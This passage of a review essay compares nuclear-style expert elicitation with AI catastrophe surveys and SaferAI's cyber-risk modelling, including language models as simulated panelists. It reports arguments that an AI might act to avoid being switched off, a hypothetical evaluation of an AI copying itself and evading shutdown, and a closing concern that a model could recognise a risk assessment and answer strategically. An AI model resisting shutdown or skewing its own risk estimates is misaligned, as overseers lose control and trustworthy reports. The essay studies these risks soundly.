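Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, found a modest improvement from performance weighting. They used answers from 58 volunteers, in eight groups, to 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Performance weighting narrowed the groups' ranges by about a tenth of the span of all the answers, but it did not raise their median calibration score, which was 0.36 with equal weights. The comparison was also circular, which favoured performance weighting. Hemming and colleagues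 conclude that improvement is not guaranteed, and that decision-makers must judge whether it justifies the time and expense.

Calibration questions account for much of the expense. In one reef study, the team struggled to find questions whose answers would be known within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely. Cooke and colleagues reply that analysts have to write clear questions anyway, and that doing so often suggests measurements they can use for calibration. They consider it harder to find analysts who understand the statistics and can explain them to experts and sponsors.

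Ten or twenty extra questions add little to the cost of a large nuclear panel, and a warning like the one about the soil and plants panel may be more useful than the weights.

### Very small probabilities

None of these evaluations tests experts on very small probabilities. The outermost quantiles are 5 and 95 percent, so no score depends on a stated probability below 5 percent. Ten questions hardly test even the 5 percent tails. Cooke chose an information score that is insensitive to the tails because experts' answers reveal little about the tails' shape.

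Some of the 33 studies concerned rare events, such as tectonic threats to radioactive waste sites in Japan. But researchers can write a calibration question about a low rate only if someone has counted enough cases to measure it, as with the beef samples, of which 1.8 percent tested positive.

A direct test of much smaller probabilities would need far more questions. Suppose the 580 calibration questions in the 49 studies had instead asked about 580 unrelated events, and the experts had given each a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance that none of the events happened would be 94 percent if the experts were right, and still 56 percent if the true probabilities were ten times higher.

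Scoring is also awkward when the likely answer is zero. Some of the reef experts gave zero as both their lowest value and their best estimate, but the classical model requires these numbers to differ. Hemming and colleagues replaced the lowest value with 0.00001. A true value of zero then counted as falling below the expert's range, which lowered the scores of experts who had correctly expected zero. When they changed the true answers to two such questions from 0 to 0.000011, the median calibration score of the equal-weight pools rose from 0.36 to more than 0.53.

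An analyst who uses performance weights for a rare accident therefore assumes that experts who judge ordinary quantities well also judge remote possibilities well. This is plausible for overconfidence, since someone whose 90 percent ranges are too narrow probably also underestimates the chance of extreme values. It is less plausible for the ability to notice an overlooked cause, as one NUREG-1150 expert did with the flawed steam generator tubes.

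## Asking experts directly for the probability of an AI catastrophe

The engineers behind WASH-1400 judged individual steps of an accident, and none of them gave a probability for core melt as a whole. Researchers who study AI catastrophe have mostly described the whole catastrophe and asked people how likely it is. The two most elaborate attempts are a forecasting tournament from 2022 and a 2026 survey of 272 experts. The tournament's AI experts gave a 0.35 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, while the survey's experts gave more than 20 percent for some kinds of AI catastrophe by the same year. Much of the difference probably comes from how the organisers defined a catastrophe.

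### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good ones.

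Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward the people who made them. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and score better the closer they get. The hope is that a careful group's answers will be close to the truth, so the best way to predict them is to look for the truth.

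The organisers counted it as a catastrophe if AI killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and as extinction if AI reduced the population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| By the year | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
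|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high.

The gap may have less to do with AI than it seems, because experts and superforecasters also disagree about nuclear risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that nuclear experts gave a median probability of 0.55 percent for extinction through nuclear weapons by 2100, about seven times the superforecasters' median of 0.074 percent. Participants who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from general views about how fragile civilisation is, which knowledge of machine learning would not settle.

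Recruitment may also have widened the gap. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full report: about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists regard AI as a leading danger. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The 30 AI experts had volunteered for months of debate about human extinction, so they may not be the fair sample of the technical community that SSHAC wanted in a panel.

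### Four months of argument

The teams argued about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it could or would kill nearly everyone. Those with low estimates pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and that people would defend themselves and keep AI away from critical systems. Those with high estimates thought an AI might act first to avoid being switched off, perhaps with engineered pathogens, and would need to succeed only once. They also expected people to hand over control to AI because it would be efficient.

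Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world just as profoundly. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

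Neither side persuaded the other much, although both had money at stake. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence methodically. They think it more likely that participants looked for support for what they already believed, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Some participants blamed the format, recalling waits of more than a week for replies from teammates they knew only by username.

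The worried participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This matters for SSHAC's procedure, in which experts estimate the views of their whole field and nobody checks the estimates. Such estimates were checked in the tournament, and people with strong views tended to think their colleagues' views were closer to their own than they were.

Participants who predicted others' answers well gave lower risk estimates. Among the AI experts, the best fifth had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, against 3 percent for the whole group. Using only their answers would resemble performance weighting, except that the test measures how well experts predict other people's answers instead of the facts. It would also leave only five experts. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better on this test only because they predicted one another well, which may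 simply mean that they belong to a small community whose members often compare forecasts.

To find out whether more time would reduce disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they understood one another's arguments but had hardly converged.

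The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One candidate was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they gave such a finding only about a 1 percent chance. Even the answer to the most informative question was expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

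The two groups' views were closer than their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. When the institute extended the question to the next 1,000 years and included collapses that would halve the population, the worried group put the probability of catastrophe at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, but a survey that asked only about 2100 would make it look like a dispute about whether AI is dangerous at all.

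### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four concerned AI progress. Three were about standard tests of AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to what then happened:

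| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But the results are closely related because faster AI progress raises all four scores, so they are much weaker evidence than that. They also concern how fast AI improves, and both sides in the 2023 study agreed that very powerful AI was coming.

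The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in climate technology too, but there they were less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Participants' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each of the long-term risks. Weighting participants by their scores on the short-term questions, as in Cooke's method, would therefore probably not have favoured either camp.

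The questions may also have tested the wrong skill. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone can score well on such questions by expecting the world to carry on as before, so a good score is weak evidence of how well they can judge the chance of a sudden change.

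Shorter and more frequent tests could provide better evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. It cites an experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. At first both AI researchers and superforecasters guessed much too low. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Forecasters can therefore get quick feedback that was seldom available in reactor safety, at least on questions about what AI systems can do.

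### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see the group's answers before each new one. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds from September to November 2025. They invited 826 people, drawn from a database of researchers and conference attendees and from participants' nominations of colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. They also recruited through professional networks and a public form for volunteers. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. The final group had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds.

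The study divides AI risk into 24 domains, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the domains they said they knew, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each domain, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. For example, one expert on discrimination put 70 points on "substantial" harm and 30 on "severe". In later rounds, experts saw other people's comments and histograms of the group's answers, and could change their ratings.

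The researchers asked for two sets of answers. In the first, organisations and governments carry on as before. In the second, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five domains with the highest expected severity:

| Domain | Carrying on as before | 95 percent confidence interval | With practical efforts |
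|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm if nothing changed. Even with practical efforts to reduce the risk, they gave every domain at least 5 percent. The confidence intervals measure how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

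### What counted as catastrophic

The Delphi study's definition of catastrophic harm covers ten kinds of damage. More than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state or human extinction would each qualify. The tournament's threshold was the death of 10 percent of the world's population, or about 800 million people. An expert could therefore give 20 percent in the Delphi study and 0.35 percent in the tournament without contradiction.

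The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others, since $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. A loss of $50 billion now falls in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". The scale also sets no period over which to count losses. One expert doubted that practical efforts could keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year. One year's loss of that size would fall into the same gap, but five years' losses would total $100 billion and count as "catastrophic".

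The 24 probabilities can't be added up to give an overall risk. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would fit under both of the top two domains. If the domains were independent, with probabilities of 10 percent for 18 of them and 5 percent for the other six, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.89

If the domains instead described the same few events, the chance could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any single domain. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this overall probability and warn readers not to infer it.

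### How wording and averaging change the answer

Small changes in a question's wording can change experts' answers even when the catastrophe is clearly defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10 percent that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, although that is only one way the first outcome could happen. A third group estimated the probability of the first outcome within the next 100 years. Their median was 5 percent, but their mean was 14.4 percent because a minority gave very high answers.

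The tournament's organisers found a far larger effect when they surveyed the public. People who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10 million, gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. One likely reason is anchoring, since a percentage scale draws attention to numbers between 1 and 99. A staff member at the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had firm opinions, but the organisers had not tested this. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would exceed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

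The studies are also hard to compare because they report different averages. The tournament's organisers reported medians, which a few very high estimates barely affect. Saeri and colleagues reported means, as NUREG-1150's analysts did when they pooled their panels' distributions. Saeri and colleagues also note that their experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, so some of the difference between the two studies may come from the choice of average.

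### Compared with nuclear practice

| | Nuclear panels | 2022 tournament | 2026 Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | One physical quantity, such as the pressure at which a containment fails | A number of deaths by a certain date | Any of ten kinds of harm, by 2030 |
| Shared evidence | Common data, issue papers, meetings and months of preparation | Team discussions and written arguments | Histograms and comments from earlier rounds |
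| Training in probability | Half a day in NUREG-1150 | None described, though superforecasters had experience | None described |
| Calibration questions | Only in some studies, such as those using Cooke's method | Short-term questions, scored by mid-2025 | None described |
| Recorded reasoning | Each expert's reasons, published with the answers | Written rationales and team summaries | Anonymous comments, with a selection published |

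The tournament is closer to nuclear practice than the Delphi study. Its questions were precise, and it has since tested its participants on other forecasts, which NUREG-1150 never did. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalists would not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart, but they acknowledge that their experts had no forecasting record and may be poorly calibrated.

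The biggest difference from nuclear practice is the evidence the experts shared. When NUREG-1150's experts disagreed about whether a reactor's hot leg would fail, they could compare simulations and ask at what temperature steel gives way, and readers can follow how this evidence led to each answer. The tournament's participants shared arguments about what goals an AI might have or how people might respond, with few measurements to check them against. Their written reasons show what they considered, but not how they arrived at 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

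### Why researchers ask anyway

Karger argues that governments already rely on such probabilities without stating them. When legislators debate AI risk, they assume that it is large enough to matter but rarely say how large. Published forecasts give people specific numbers to dispute, and repeating the questions shows whether opinion is changing. Economists have tracked inflation forecasts in a similar way since the 1960s. Karger does not claim that the numbers are accurate, and he says that nobody yet knows how to elicit very low probabilities well.

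Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about how likely various global disasters are. They found no single best method, but wanted researchers to use Delphi studies and other structured elicitation more. They also found that people often repeat badly produced estimates when better ones exist. A careful survey may be worth having even if it is unreliable, because people will otherwise quote something worse.

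Surveys may also be more useful for setting priorities than for measuring risk. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction differed by a factor of eight. Livermore and EPRI likewise ranked nuclear sites similarly but disagreed about how often strong earthquakes would strike them. However, a government cannot tell from a shared ranking how much to spend in total. When asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these dangers, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first.

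Saeri and colleagues go further and use the absolute numbers. They argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and their public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cites this as a reason for stronger controls. But they also describe 10 percent as a reference level for comparing the domains, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some domains above or below it. The guidelines they cite are for American dams, where engineers assess the failure of a particular structure. Such limits are hard to apply to a category that includes both a $100 billion loss and the end of humanity.

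## Building AI risk estimates from elicited steps

The experts in the 2026 Delphi study judged whole categories of harm rather than working step by step, as nuclear panels did with accidents. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for bringing AI risk assessment closer to nuclear practice. Its first application, to cyberattacks, needed thousands of estimates, and a language model supplied most of them. The method therefore depends partly on whether AI systems can serve as experts on AI risk.

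### From an attack scenario to yearly damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps. Analysts first choose a scenario, defined by who attacks, whom they attack and how. Standard lists of attackers, targets and attack types give 560 combinations, so analysts keep a few that are realistic, have been common or show a distinct way AI could help the attacker.

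Next they describe the scenario with four quantities: how many groups attempt the attack, how often each group tries, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. An attempt succeeds only if the attackers complete every stage, such as entering a network, spreading through it and encrypting the files. Each stage has a probability conditional on completing the stages before it, as in a nuclear event tree.

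The third step is to estimate all these numbers for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. This baseline comes mainly from past incidents and crime statistics, and a specialist reviews it. To test the review, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities and their justifications, then sent all twelve to one specialist, who objected to the three false ones.

In the fourth step, analysts choose an indicator of what an AI system can do. So far they have used benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks ranked by difficulty. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. SaferAI calls the increase "uplift". The sixth step combines the estimates by simulation.

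A hypothetical scenario shows how uplift accumulates:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $78 million | 3.9 |

The chance of success is the product of three stage probabilities, which is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 without AI and 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18 with it. No stage becomes more than 25 percent more likely, but the expected damage rises by a factor of 3.9. SaferAI's analysts divide this increase among its causes by comparing logarithms. The higher chance of success accounts for ln 1.8 ÷ ln 3.9, or 43 percent, of the increase. Defenders can use this breakdown to see where AI helps attackers most.

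Errors multiply in the same way. If an expert set all six inputs (the three stages and the three other numbers) 25 percent too high, the total would be about 3.8 times the correct value (1.25⁶).

Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculates the damage. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the result is a linear pool with equal weights. NUREG-1150 pooled the experts' answers to each question separately, whereas SaferAI pools their totals. Pooling totals keeps each expert's answers together, so someone who expects both many attackers and heavy damage contributes some very high totals.

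### The IDEA protocol and its four-part question

SaferAI questions its experts with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a modified Delphi procedure that researchers have also used in environmental risk assessment and political science. Experts first make their own estimates, then discuss them as a group and can revise them. Analysts combine the revised estimates.

For each quantity, the expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Suppose the question is how likely a criminal group is to develop working malware with an AI system that can solve a certain coding task. She might give a low of 25 percent, a high of 60 percent and a best guess of 40 percent, and be 80 percent confident in that range. Nuclear panels usually fixed the confidence level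 and asked for the matching quantiles, whereas under IDEA the expert chooses a range first and then states her confidence in it. IDEA's designers expect this order to reduce overconfidence.

The analysts then fit a curve to the four numbers. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For counts and dollar amounts they use a PERT distribution, which has a lower limit *a*, a most likely value *m* and an upper limit *b*. Its mean is

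(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6

If the most likely number of attacking groups is 100 and the fitted limits are 50 and 450, the mean is 150. The curve assigns zero probability to values above its upper limit. This is a weakness when estimating damage, because a few enormous losses may account for much of the expected total. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

### Nine cyber models and one human panel

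*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measures AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, in which moderately capable attackers hold a small company's data to ransom. The scenario required estimates of ten numbers at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had up to 50 questions to answer in two rounds, giving a range and written reasons for each. This took weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the team instructed the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each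 of five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. Systems able to solve every benchmark task raised it much further. But the size of the increase depended heavily on who was estimating. The team also ran the ransomware scenario with the language model, and the human experts' estimates gave a larger increase in total risk than the model's did, in places by more than a factor of ten.

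The model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates for numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying two estimates that are each 70 percent lower makes the total about eleven times smaller (1 ÷ 0.3²). Murray and colleagues accept that their results for the other scenarios may be systematically too low.

The human experts' combined distribution was also very wide. A minority of very high values pulled its mean above the middle half of the distribution, as in Livermore's earthquake study. The experts were more uncertain about more capable AI systems, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen those systems in use. The language model's ranges were narrower and showed no clear trend with capability.

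Some of the human answers were questionable too. If experts knew when their views were unusual, they would give wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

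In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, the AI of 2025 reduced the modeled risk. The language model's written reasons suggested that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers. Part of the reduction came from the shape of the ranges. In the PERT example above, the most likely number of groups was 100 and the mean was 150. If an estimator raises the most likely number to 110 but gives narrow limits of 90 and 130, the mean number of groups falls to 110, a drop of more than a quarter, even though the best guess went up.

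Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures without further validation. Cyberattacks are frequent, so these figures can be checked against actual events in a way that estimates for core melts could not. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, something in the model is probably wrong. But the records are poor because attackers hide their failures and companies often hide their losses.

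For other AI risks, experts have even less evidence to check their estimates against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on biological attacks have no equivalent of the cyber incident databases and must reason about attacks that have never happened. For the risk of an AI system escaping human control, experts don't even have a baseline without AI to start from.

### Do smaller questions give better answers?

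Experts often find narrow questions easier, but splitting a question can lose information. An expert asked whether attackers can enter a network can draw on how often attackers get in by any route. If analysts instead split the question by route, the estimate leaves out any route they forgot. Murray and colleagues add that experts may imagine different versions of the same step, so that the combined estimate describes no realistic attack.

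Experts can also agree on every step and still reject the total because they disagree with how the analysts connected the steps. For instance, they might expect profitable attacks to attract more criminals, or heavy losses to make companies improve their defences. An analyst could detect this by also asking each expert for the total. One NUREG-1150 expert made this comparison himself, estimating the overall chance of a pipe failure before working through the pieces.

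### Bands instead of precise probabilities

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) consider precise probabilities inappropriate where there is little or no historical data. In their framework, PRA for AI, assessors assign each risk to a likelihood band and a severity band, each covering roughly an order of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a "report card" for the AI system.

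The framework also searches for risks differently. SaferAI selects a few representative scenarios, while Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors go through the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge and the tools and access it has. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm, and also work backward from possible harms to what would make them possible. Murray and colleagues call this systematic but potentially overwhelming. They summarise its likelihood estimate as a product of three probabilities:

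P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an assessor puts the probabilities of three steps in the bands 10 to 100 percent, 1 to 10 percent and 1 to 10 percent, their product could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1 percent. This range spans a factor of a thousand because each band spans a factor of ten, so choosing a single band for the final answer still takes judgment.

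Bands make it harder to mistake a rough guess for a measurement, but they can hide changes that matter. A fourfold rise in expected damage, as in the ransomware example, might leave a risk in the same band. Bands therefore suit a first survey of many dangers, while SaferAI's approach is more useful for deciding which stage of an attack to defend.

Twenty-two specialists at a workshop reached a similar view of precision. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that they doubted whether current data justify very detailed models, but saw value in combining several weak sources to get at least the order of magnitude. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so this is partly the developers' own assessment of their methods.

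### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers can show they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories commit to modelling these risks and ultimately to estimating the likelihood and severity of each, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

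Under the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories should in many cases use "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define the state of the art in risk modelling, and that specialists have not agreed on what it is. A developer could therefore defend using SaferAI's simulations, Wisakanto's bands or something simpler.

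The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. European regulators are starting to enforce a duty to estimate risks before there is an agreed way to do so. The US NRC published its agency-wide guidance on expert elicitation almost 50 years after WASH-1400.

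The right method also depends on what the estimate is for. Jackson and colleagues point out that a rough or low estimate can be enough to choose between safety measures. A regulator checking whether a risk stays below a limit needs an upper bound, which a model of a few selected scenarios cannot provide.

### Language models as panelists

Human panels are too slow and expensive to fill in hundreds of numbers every time a new AI system appears. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether language models could replace the panels. One model answers as five experts with different backgrounds, each of whom gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. A model acting as mediator summarises the answers anonymously, and the simulated experts then revise their estimates.

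Since nobody knows the true probability that a given attack will succeed, Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on questions with known answers, much as Cooke does with calibration questions. They took published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, and removed one AI system's success rate. The panel had to estimate that rate from the remaining results and descriptions of the systems. This test used a single round without mediation.

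For the two leading models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. A correlation can be perfect even if every estimate is twice the true value, but the average errors were also small, at 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Averaging the other systems' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

The panel did much worse when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks. Within each type of task, the correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two benchmarks. Knowing which AI systems had taken the test accounted for most of the difference, so the panelists seem to have relied on training data about well-known systems. They probably have much less information for estimating how many criminal groups will attempt an attack.

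The ranges were less reliable than the estimates. They contained the true value in 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals, since the panelists attached no confidence level to them. Still, an analyst who treated them as 90 percent ranges would be overconfident on every benchmark. The NRC's pipe experts were also overconfident on their practice questions.

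Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts:

| Human study | Where the language models agreed | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Developing malware with AI help | GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one human panel on average | Claude Opus 4.1 was 13 points from the same panel, mostly above it |
| SaferAI's ransomware scenario | Most probabilities | Numbers of attackers and attempts |
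| Sea-level rise from melting ice sheets | Wider ranges for later dates and greater warming | For 2050 with high warming, about 65 mm against the experts' 120 mm |

In the malware study, two human panels differed by almost 17 points on average, so GPT-5.1 was closer to one panel than the panels were to each other. Agreement between models and experts was generally best near known baselines and worst for distant dates and very capable AI systems, where an analyst most needs help. Such agreement also shows only that the models resemble the experts, who may be wrong.

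The ransomware study shows a practical advantage of automated panels, which are much easier than human panels to reconvene to correct an ambiguous question. The language models' estimates of ransom payments were far lower than the experts'. The briefing gave both a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and most of the automated panelists had multiplied the two, as their written reasons showed. Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human medians.

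AI systems have also become good at forecasting events. Lorenz and Fritz cite 2024 work in which language models approached the accuracy of human crowds when the models could look up information or when researchers combined several models' answers.

That makes it harder to dismiss AI panelists as poor judges of probability in general. But the answers to forecasting questions eventually become known. Lorenz and Fritz stress that a risk model needs a different kind of estimate, such as how often an attacker with certain abilities would succeed against a certain defence. No single event can settle that, so a good forecasting record, like a good score on calibration questions, is only indirect evidence that a panelist can estimate it well.

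### How many experts is one model?

Estimates from five expert personas on one language model are not independent. In the repeat of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points, respectively. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

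Statisticians can express the effect of shared errors as an equivalent number of independent experts. If *n* experts are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. For example:

| Correlation between errors | 5 panelists count as | 100 panelists count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
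| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Human experts who share data and training are also far from independent. But personas on one model share all their training, so their errors are probably much more alike, and adding personas would then provide almost no new information. Nobody has measured how correlated these errors are for the quantities in SaferAI's models, since that would require knowing the true values. Still, it seems safer to treat the estimates for eight of the nine cyber scenarios as coming from one expert than from five.

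The narrow spread among personas can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round answers and at disagreement between models instead. Using models from several developers would help, though the models may still share errors because they learn from much of the same text.

### AI systems as judges of AI risk

Jackson and colleagues warn that using language models to estimate the risks of language models could be circular. A capable model might detect that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give biased or even strategic answers. In the few comparisons with human experts so far, models have not consistently given lower risk estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates than SaferAI's experts for the number of attackers and the amount of damage, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the human panel in the malware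 study. But these comparisons could easily miss a bias that appears only in more capable systems or only on the most important questions.

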